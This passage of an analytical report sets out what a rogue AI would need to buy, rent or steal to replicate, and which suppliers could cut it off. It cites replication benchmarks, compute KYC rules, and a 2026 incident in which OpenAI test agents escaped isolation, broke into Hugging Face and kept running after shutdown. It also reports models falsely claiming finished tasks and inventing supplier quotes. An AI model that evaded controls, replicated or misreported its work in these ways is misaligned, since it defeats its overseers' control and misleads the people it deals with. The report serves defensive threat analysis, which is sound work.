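| Technical support scams | $54 million | $1.46 billion |

Investment fraud grew about thirtyfold, though some of the increase may come from more people reporting it. Reported investment fraud rose both in 2022, when ransom payments fell, and in 2023, when they reached a record, so the timing doesn't support the idea that criminals turned to it as ransomware became less profitable. The two crimes also need different skills and staff. A ransomware affiliate breaks into company networks, while a scam compound needs hundreds of people to exchange messages with victims for weeks.

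Displacement is easier to show within a single trade, where the same people keep the same customers. Garantex's customers received their old balances at Grinex, and Huione Guarantee's sellers reopened on Tudou. Anderson and colleagues thought governments were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run services for other criminals, and argued for spending more on catching offenders and less on products such as antivirus software. Garantex is a hard case for that advice. Police in India arrested its technical administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, who died in custody in August 2025, but Grinex stayed open for another eight months.

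## What a misaligned AI would have to buy, rent or steal

Police could arrest Garantex's administrator, but a misaligned AI running itself would have no administrator to arrest, so defenders would have to rely more on cutting it off from its suppliers. Nobody has a leaked ledger from such a system, so the evidence comes from threat analyses, in which researchers list the steps an AI would have to take outside its developer's control and look for something that would stop it. These analyses can identify suppliers the system would depend on, but they can't measure how long losing one would set it back.

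### The list of needs

An AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until processors run it. To keep running without its developer's consent, a system would need:

- compute, meaning processors and time to use them
- electricity for the processors and their cooling
- a copy of its own weights, or an account with a service that runs the model
- network access, to act on the world and keep its copies in contact
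- money, unless it steals everything else
- accounts with cloud companies, exchanges, email providers and similar services
- human helpers, for jobs such as signing a contract or installing a server

The weights differ from anything a spammer had to buy because nobody can recall a copied file, whereas a cloud company can take back a server and a bank can close an account. If the AI has no copy of the weights and reaches the model through its developer's service, the developer can close its account.

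Money can replace several of the other items. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring resources. Ransomware groups had more trouble than this implies because their members wanted ordinary money and needed an exchange like BTC-e to get it. An AI could skip that step if the firm renting it servers accepted cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls agents that nobody can shut down "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" and notes that they might hold cryptocurrency wallets. But a wallet protects only an agent's money, so the company that owns the server can still switch it off.

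The table's ratings are judgements, not measurements, of how well each need meets the four tests for a chokepoint: there are few willing suppliers, switching between them is hard, somebody is able and willing to refuse service, and defenders can act before the attacker finds a replacement. "Strong" means the service would probably pass all four tests, and "weak" means it would fail most of them.

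| Need | Developer's servers | Rented cloud machines | Hijacked or privately bought hardware | Protected by a state or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Strong: one supplier | Partial: providers can refuse, but there are many | Partial: owners can clean hijacked machines, but bought ones are hard to find | Weak, though exporters can limit new chips |
| Electricity | Strong | Partial: the provider controls it | Weak at small sites | Weak |
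| Model weights | Strong until a copy leaves | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Network access | Strong | Partial: the provider can disconnect a machine | Weak: many possible carriers | Weak at home, partial abroad |
| Money | Not needed | Partial: some issuers and exchanges can freeze it | Partial for bought hardware, not needed for hijacked | Weak: the protector pays |
| Accounts | Strong | Partial: easy to close, often easy to replace | Weak | Weak |
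| Human helpers | Not needed | Weak: seldom needed | Partial: buying and installing hardware takes people | Weak: the protector has staff |

### METR's search for a barrier

In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. Rogue replication means that an AI makes and runs copies of itself on computers outside its developer's control. In the scenario, AI agents get hold of their weights, earn money, acquire compute and run more copies, until there may be thousands or millions of them, each as productive as a human professional. METR looked for a decisive barrier to this and didn't find one.

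METR based its revenue estimate on scams that use fake business emails to redirect payments. It calculated that AI agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that market. The FBI counted $2.77 billion in reported American losses in 2024, and 5% of that is only $139 million, so METR's estimate requires a broader count of losses. METR also thought that the agents could probably get hardware by getting past basic customer checks or by buying gaming chips from ordinary shops. It estimated that such chips provided about 10% of the compute then available for running AI models.

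Finding no decisive barrier to rogue replication does not show that it is likely. An AI that has to get past four independent obstacles, with a 70% chance at each, gets past all four only about 24% of the time.

METR researchers disagreed about how large a rogue population could become, and sceptics' objections have also focused on scale. They argue that a large operation is easier to find than a small one, because more copies doing more work leave more traces. They also think defenders should focus on stopping the AI from buying compute. Online fraud is hard to prevent, but the money is useful to the AI only if somebody will sell it processors, and the sellers of the best processors are large companies that governments can regulate. An AI that gets some chips this way will still have far fewer than the leading AI companies, whose models will keep improving.

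People who take rogue replication seriously can accept much of this. They reply that the world already has many AI chips that nobody tracks, and that some firms rent out powerful servers with hardly any identity check. They think a rogue AI could survive in many small, separate groups, even if it never controlled a significant share of the world's chips. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since an AI might be impossible to eradicate and still be unable to grow.

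### A month's rent

The cost of renting compute gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to grow. Suppose the weights take up 5 terabytes, a plausible size for a very large model. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so 32 of them, in four servers, can hold the model with some room to spare. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, then:

monthly rent = 32 chips × $5 × 730 hours = $116,800

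The price is an assumption, and the rent rises or falls in proportion to it. One chip costs $3,650 a month. The incomes of some earlier criminal businesses would have paid for very different numbers of chips:

| Income | Per month | Chips it would rent |
|---|---|---|
| MaxiDed, before staff and offices | About $3,300 | Less than 1 |
| vDOS, peak revenue | $42,000 | 11 |
| RX-Promotion, average profit | $182,000 | 49 |
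| 5% of reported American losses to fake business emails, 2024 | $11.5 million | About 3,200 |

A successful pharmacy program could have paid the rent for one copy of the model with some money left over, but a large booter couldn't have. People earned that money, though, and an AI might earn more or less. It wouldn't need a salary, and 32 chips can work on many tasks at once. If they handled 100 tasks at a time, each task would have to bring in an average of about $1,170 a month to cover the rent.

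To multiply, the AI has to earn more than its rent. The time it needs to save the first month's rent for a second set of chips is:

months to add a copy = monthly rent ÷ (monthly income − monthly rent)

This takes three and a half months at an income of $150,000 a month, but three years at $120,000. A small drop in income therefore slows growth a lot, and competition could easily cause one. If criminals have a model of similar ability, they can run the same frauds, and they don't have to hide what is using the servers. The more criminals do this, the less each fraud is likely to earn.

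### When a cloud company closes the account

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation about how to detect an AI outside human control. They concluded that the most reliable place to look was the traffic to the companies that run advanced models, because only a few cloud providers worldwide have the capacity to run them. They use "chokepoint" to mean a place where defenders could notice the AI. To stop it, defenders would also need the other providers to turn it away.

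As with spam hosting, there may be few current suppliers, but there are many potential ones. The largest models need the kind of equipment that big providers have, but an order of 32 chips is small enough for many smaller firms to fill. Bollinger and colleagues also point out that the cloud companies that can see the traffic aren't the organisations that monitor AI for safety risks. A provider needs to be told which customer to disconnect, but can then do it within minutes.

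How much the AI would lose when a provider expels it depends on how it pays. In the example with an income of $150,000 and a surplus of about $33,000 a month, an AI that has paid for a month in advance and is expelled halfway through forfeits $58,400. If it then needs five days to find another provider, it misses another $5,500 of surplus. The total is nearly two months' surplus, so an AI expelled more often than about once every two months would run out of money. If it pays by the hour, it loses only the $5,500. A refundable deposit that the provider could keep after misconduct would therefore matter more than the speed of the expulsion, for the same reason that a holdback made losing a merchant account so expensive.

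### Checking who rents the chips

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several researchers have proposed the same rule for cloud companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general argument for regulating AI through compute. Large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can deny users access to chips, governments can count chips and measure their use, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Algorithms and datasets lack these advantages because anyone can copy them.

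Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies identify each large customer and its owners, keep records, and tell the government about customers who fit a high-risk profile. A company wouldn't have to read the customer's data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim preferred this to controls on chip sales alone, because a provider can suspend a cloud customer at any time, but a chip can't be taken back once it has been exported.

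In a footnote, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that the customer is an AI trying to acquire compute to copy itself, and suggested that providers confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Their scheme wouldn't catch many such customers, though, because it covers the training of the most powerful models and leaves out the compute needed to run them. They suggested a threshold at the level of models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. An AI paying $116,800 a month would take about 36 years to spend that much, although it would reach the same amount of computation sooner because chips have improved.

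A lower threshold would catch more rogue AIs, but also many more ordinary businesses. It would also be harder to enforce on dishonest customers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their transactions into smaller ones, and Egan and Heim expected cloud customers to try something similar. Providers could look for this by sharing information, but competition law may restrict such sharing.

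Cloud companies might need pressure from regulators before they turned paying customers away, as banks did before they followed the reporting rules. According to Egan and Heim, few American banks complied between 1972 and 1985, when regulators didn't enforce the rules. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with financial crime rules. If cloud companies had to check their customers, the cost would fall on lawful customers too.

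### What the law requires now

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a general rule for cloud companies. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that American providers would have had to identify the owners behind all their accounts and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The AGORA database of AI policies lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

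A more recent rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, made customer checks a condition of certain licences to export AI chips to China. The buyer must screen the chips' remote users and keep out anyone prohibited under American export rules.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to companies whose ultimate owners are there. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre's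 refusal to supply enough information counts as a warning sign.

These checks could make it harder to rent chips anonymously, but they were designed to look for owners in particular countries, not for a rogue AI, so a customer without such an owner would pass. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines the number of chips with their speed. That is roughly 330 B200 chips, about ten times as many as in the rental example. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this threshold notably low. That is reasonable when considering companies that train models, but the threshold is high for an AI that only needs to run one.

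The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department previously advised that export controls didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the department clearly has the authority for every part of the rule.

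### Hijacked and privately bought machines

Spammers who lost a host could fall back on millions of infected home computers. A large AI model couldn't use them nearly as well. Suppose the 5-terabyte model is divided among home computers with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory each. It needs 313 of them, and the computation for each token, about three-quarters of a word, has to pass through them all in turn. If each handover takes 0.03 seconds, a token takes 9.4 seconds and a thousand words take about three and a half hours. The network could work on many texts at once, but each would be just as slow, and the whole chain would stop whenever someone switched off one of the computers.

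Hijacked servers in a data centre would be much faster. But their owners have more reason to notice, since 32 chips rent for more than $100,000 a month. Once the owners know, cleaning the machines takes away the AI's compute directly, as Microsoft's cleanup did to Rustock. The AI can still grow if it breaks into new servers faster than defenders clean the old ones.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that shutting down servers will stop working once an AI can replicate reliably. This doesn't follow from reliable replication alone. If each copy produces *g* new copies a month and defenders remove a share *s* of all copies, then:

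copies next month = copies this month × (1 + *g* − *s*)

If *g* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.30, the population shrinks by 5% a month, even though every copy can replicate. If *s* is 0.20 instead, it grows by 5% a month. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also argues that copies that are better at avoiding removal or making money will gradually replace the others. That would lower *s* or raise *g*, so defenders who were winning at first might not stay ahead.

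Buying hardware avoids both the cloud company and the angry owner. If a server with eight B200 chips costs $500,000, the four in the example cost $2 million, or about 17 months' rent. They draw up to about 57 kilowatts, roughly the average use of several dozen American homes. An electricity company would have little reason to question that at a commercial address. But people have to receive, install and repair the servers, and any of them could report the operation or be arrested. Defenders who found the site could also seize the $2 million of equipment, which would set the AI back much further than losing a rental account.

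### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An AI based on such a model doesn't have to steal its weights, and its developer can't switch it off. Guarding the weights, the strongest protection in the table, therefore doesn't work against such an AI.

The remaining requirement is compute, and a smaller model needs less of it. At the same price per chip, a model that fits on a single eight-chip server would cost $29,200 a month to rent, and one that fits on a single chip $3,650. Some models run on a good home computer, which also avoids the difficulty of dividing a model among hundreds of machines. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an AI spreading on its own initiative faces more barriers than one people deploy deliberately. The paper adds that those barriers are likely to fall as small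 downloadable models improve, and that a capable AI might also switch to a smaller model or use cheaper ways of running one.

A smaller model may also earn less. Anyone can download it, so criminals and honest businesses can offer the same services at close to the cost of running it. If an AI switched to a smaller model, the replacement also might not have the same abilities or pursue the same goals as the original.

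The law does little to restrict access to model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed an earlier export control on the weights of advanced models. The government had already said it wouldn't enforce the framework containing that control. Export controls could also do little about copies of weights that are already public.

### A developer or government that won't switch it off

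An AI running on its developer's own servers seems the easiest to stop. The developer controls the compute, electricity, network and accounts, and usually holds every copy of the weights. No other supplier can step in. But the developer must recognise the problem and be willing to act against a system that may be earning it a lot of money.

Bollinger and colleagues consider a version of this more urgent than an escape. In their second threat model, an institution deploys an AI legitimately, and the AI gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The operators find it useful, review its work less carefully, and hand over decisions without meaning to. The AI doesn't have to buy or steal anything, because the institution pays its bills. Outsiders could ask a cloud company to cut the institution off, but that would mean dropping a lawful customer on disputed evidence. Nuvei allegedly kept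 processing Reimage's payments for years after a card network fined it, and a company that believed in its AI might be even more reluctant to give it up.

A government could protect an AI because it found the system useful or wanted to keep it from a rival. Local suppliers would then have no reason to refuse service and might not be allowed to. The Russian token A7A5 is a partial precedent. A state-owned bank supported it, but it still suffered when Grinex closed because its users needed to trade with people abroad. A protected AI would have a similar weakness if the government protecting it relied on imported chips. Export controls could slow the AI's growth, but they couldn't switch off the chips the country already had.

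### Switching off everything

If an AI had already spread around the world, defenders might not know which servers to target. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme steps that the United States could conceivably take alone against an AI assumed to pose an imminent and catastrophic threat.

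The first step is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimated that it would take about 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Many computers inside buildings might survive, and damage to the power grid could leave people less able to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack.

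Vermeer then considered shutting down the internet. Twelve organisations operate the root servers of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses, and nine are headquartered in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would probably still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of the information. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private links.

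The third option is to release specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for compute, or find and delete it. Vermeer thought these tools were speculative and could themselves get out of control. He concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and planning.

The study doesn't show that withdrawing particular services would fail. It left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thought would probably be better whenever defenders could identify a specific target. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, working out who was responsible was also a key need. On a smaller scale, a cloud company that is willing to close an account still has to identify the right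 one.

### An AI that does not seek profit

RX-Promotion, MaxiDed and the booters were businesses, and their owners would probably quit if they lost money for long enough. A misaligned AI might want money only as a means to something else, in which case raising its costs until it made a loss wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

A misaligned AI would still have to pay its bills. If it has savings *S* and spends *d* more than it earns each month, it can continue for *S*/*d* months. With $2 million and no income, the AI in the rental example could run for about 17 months, or less than nine if its rent doubled. Defenders can therefore still limit such a system by taking its money or compute, but they should expect it to use up everything it has first, whereas most criminals would stop earlier and keep what was left.

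It would be hard to estimate how long a rogue AI could last because, like MaxiDed, it might be able to run at a loss using money from a second source of income, a stolen reserve, or a human supporter.

An AI could also save money by stopping for a while. Five terabytes of weights fit on one ordinary hard drive, so storing a copy costs almost nothing. Some booter operators gave up after losing their domains, but a pause would not make an AI lose interest or need another job. To restart it, a person or a program on another computer would have to find new processors and load the weights. Until then, the AI would earn nothing and do no harm, and defenders would have time to look for the remaining copies.

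## What tests and incidents show about AI agents' reliance on outside services

An AI that had to find new processors would need to open accounts, pay for servers and install itself on them. Researchers have tested whether AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) can do this. Companies have also let agents run small shops, and in 2026 OpenAI lost control of some agents during a test.

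### AISI's replication tests

*RepliBench* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is probably the broadest public test. It divides rogue replication into four abilities and measures them with 20 families of tasks. AISI reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.

| Ability | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
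| Obtaining money and compute | Open a cloud account that requires email and text-message verification | Did well with cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency, but failed an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a working copy that can then install another | Struggled |
| Persistence | Set up command-and-control servers for a network of machines | Struggled |

AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. But the score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then:

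score = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds in about one attempt out of 15 would therefore score 50%. An agent might be able to fail 14 times at filling in a sign-up form and still succeed, but its first failure at copying weights out of a guarded data centre could set off an alarm.

The models did worst on the know-your-customer check, which required a fake identity document and a matching photograph. They all failed, often because they drew a crude card from scratch. AISI concluded that agents would have serious trouble getting into the traditional financial system without human help, but it expected later models to do much better because image generators had already improved.

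Human help may also be easier to get than a convincing fake. Reimage allegedly got merchant accounts with the help of stand-in directors, and an agent with some money could try to hire such people too. The test therefore measures whether an agent can pass an identity check alone, which is harder than getting an account by any available means.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains further results. Its replication results run to the third quarter of 2025, and the models aren't named. No public successor from 2026 seems to cover the same range of tasks, so the detailed scores are old for such a fast-moving field.

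### What a simulated supplier leaves out

Where it could, AISI replaced payment companies and cloud providers with simulations. This kept the tests safe, but a simulated cloud provider has no fraud department to recheck an account two weeks later and receives no complaints from victims. The test shows whether an agent can open an account, but the switching cost depends on how long the account lasts and how hard it is to replace.

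The booters were good at opening PayPal accounts, but few could keep taking PayPal payments once researchers began to report the accounts. A test of whether AI agents can open accounts would be more realistic if somebody kept closing the accounts and measured how long the agents took to open new ones.

AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably couldn't replicate in the real world, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could. Some of the low scores may reflect unwillingness rather than inability, which would weaken the argument. The models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing a task they hadn't started.

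### Agents that run a shop

Replication also takes money, and several experiments have tested whether an agent can earn it honestly. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

A second phase used newer models and better tools. Anthropic also made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which was one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. A second agent, appointed chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

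The shop still relied on people for nearly all physical work and for spending money. The agent could send customers a payment link, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers, so a human had to check each purchase. Anthropic's partner in the experiment, Andon Labs, had installed seven agent-run vending machines at various companies by August 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its staff could order and restock goods for the agents in return for a fee.

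Less friendly customers caused more trouble. Futurism reports that when the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the system with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined. The journalists were only playing tricks on the agent, whereas a bank or cloud company that wanted to get rid of it could have closed its account.

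In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers, and hired two people. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* puts the shop's spending at about $13,000, while *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports $2,000 in revenue. These are early figures, and some of the money presumably went on stock that Luna could still sell. But a founder of Andon Labs thought that Luna, though able to do each of a manager's tasks, lacked some strategic ability needed to make a profit.

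### Could an agent pay for its own computing?

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, which allows a fairer comparison between models. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

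Claude Opus 5 set a record in summer 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the figures may not be fully comparable because TechRepublic describes a version in which several agents compete for customers.

Whether $11,182 would cover the agent's running costs depends on how it gets its computing. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of benchmark results from Princeton University, lists the price of that earlier model as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Suppose a simulated year takes 3,000 steps, and at each one the agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 500:

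cost = 180 million × $5/million + 1.5 million × $25/million = $937.50

At that price, the record balance would cover the cost of the model about 12 times over. The number of steps is a guess, but the balance would still be enough unless that guess is far too low. An agent that buys computing this way still depends on the model's developer.

The record balance comes to about $930 a month, less than 1% of the $116,800 monthly rent for the 32 chips in the earlier example. To rent those chips, an agent would have to run about 125 equally profitable vending businesses at once. Even with the good human strategy, it would need 22, so the shortfall is partly due to how little a vending machine can earn.

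The simulation may also exaggerate how much money an agent could keep. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and paid only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Claude Opus 5's reasoning included the point that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

A real shop would face the same risk that led fake-antivirus sellers to pay refunds. An agent that ignored refund requests might make more money for a few weeks, then lose the ability to take cards because customers disputed the charges.

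### How an agent could make payments

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a service that lets an AI agent shop with a customer's card. The agent receives a substitute card number, and the cardholder sets limits on how it can be used. The issuing bank already knows who the cardholder is. The cardholder, the bank and the card network can each withdraw the agent's access. A misaligned agent would need a cardholder who didn't notice its spending or didn't object to it.

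Stablecoins require less identification. In May 2025, the American exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets software pay a website in stablecoins without opening an account there. Software can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, so nobody has to verify who controls it. An exchange would normally ask for identification before selling tokens to the agent, but a customer could pay the agent directly in tokens. The stablecoin's issuer could still freeze the agent's wallet, as Tether does with scammers' wallets, unless the agent converted its tokens first.

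### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In the best-documented incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They didn't need any of these payment systems to do it. The test measured how well the agents could exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability.

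METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

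OpenAI launched the agents and supplied their compute, but the agents also used machines that belonged to others. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, relayed traffic through an application a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's account at another company. These machines only carried out the agents' commands. The models that produced the commands ran at OpenAI, so the agents could do nothing new on the outside machines once OpenAI stopped them.

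The agents didn't need to earn money, because OpenAI paid for their computing and they used other people's accounts for the rest. The cost of the attack isn't public, but it was probably large. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, provided free by OpenAI, just to analyse what the agents had done. That is about 36 times the record Vending-Bench balance.

Agents later got hold of credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and used them to set up load balancers, which distribute network traffic among servers. An agent with its developer's credentials also doesn't need its own money, because it can order services that the developer has to pay for, at least until the developer cancels them.

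### What stopped the agents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of three episodes in less than a month, and each ended differently:

| Episode | What interrupted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of an internal software store at OpenAI, 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI takes the store offline after an outage | Tests resume on 7 July, and agents have a new message board the next day |
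| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Many runs end on 12 July, and Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July | Agents continue to attack OpenAI's own systems |
| Agents break into an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | OpenAI stops the tests and then shuts down the models | OpenAI finds and shuts down a leftover version on 29 July |

The first interruption resembles the booter takedowns. OpenAI removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt the software store, which also erased their message board, and then restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents made a new board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while an earlier message board existed.

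Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems by cutting off access, but that doesn't fully explain the decline in activity. A large share of the agents, including every central coordinator that METR identified, had stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The later activity inside OpenAI looks like displacement from Hugging Face, but some of it might have happened anyway, because agents had been attacking OpenAI's systems since before the break-in.

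OpenAI was the agents' only supplier of compute for the models themselves and could have stopped them at any time, but it took weeks to do so. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

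OpenAI's security leaders hadn't understood what the message board meant, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led to the final response came 11 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alert, so a faster shutdown procedure would have saved very little time.

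OpenAI learned partly by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier without knowing who was responsible.

Shutting everything down took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it found another version still running. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began to rebuild the affected cluster. Ending the agents' runs wouldn't have been enough, because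 later agents could have used the same material.

### An AI that pays its own way

The July incident is good evidence that a developer can stop agents running on its own servers once it notices them and decides to act. It isn't direct evidence about an AI that has its own copy of the weights and must keep finding somewhere to run them. As of late 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI that funded and hosted itself while defenders tried to cut it off.

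This may be because no current system could do it, or because none has had a reason to try. The agents in July were trying to get a better score on a test. Secretly renting servers wouldn't have helped, so it isn't surprising that they didn't. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

The evidence so far suggests that AI agents are better at breaking into computers than at running a business. Luna spent several times what it took in, while the agents in July went from one Hugging Face server to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. If this remains true, a misaligned AI would be more likely to steal compute than to earn the money to buy it. Cutting it off would then depend less on payment companies and more on the owners of hijacked servers.

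Stolen servers still have to be able to run the model. The servers the agents took over at Hugging Face processed datasets, which doesn't normally require AI chips, so they may have been useful only while OpenAI was running the model. Hugging Face also cut the agents off within about two days, so an AI that depended on those servers would soon have needed others.

Future agents may not depend on a developer in this way. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If agents based on a downloadable model carried out a similar attack, defenders would have to find the machines running the model, then persuade or force whoever controlled those machines to act.
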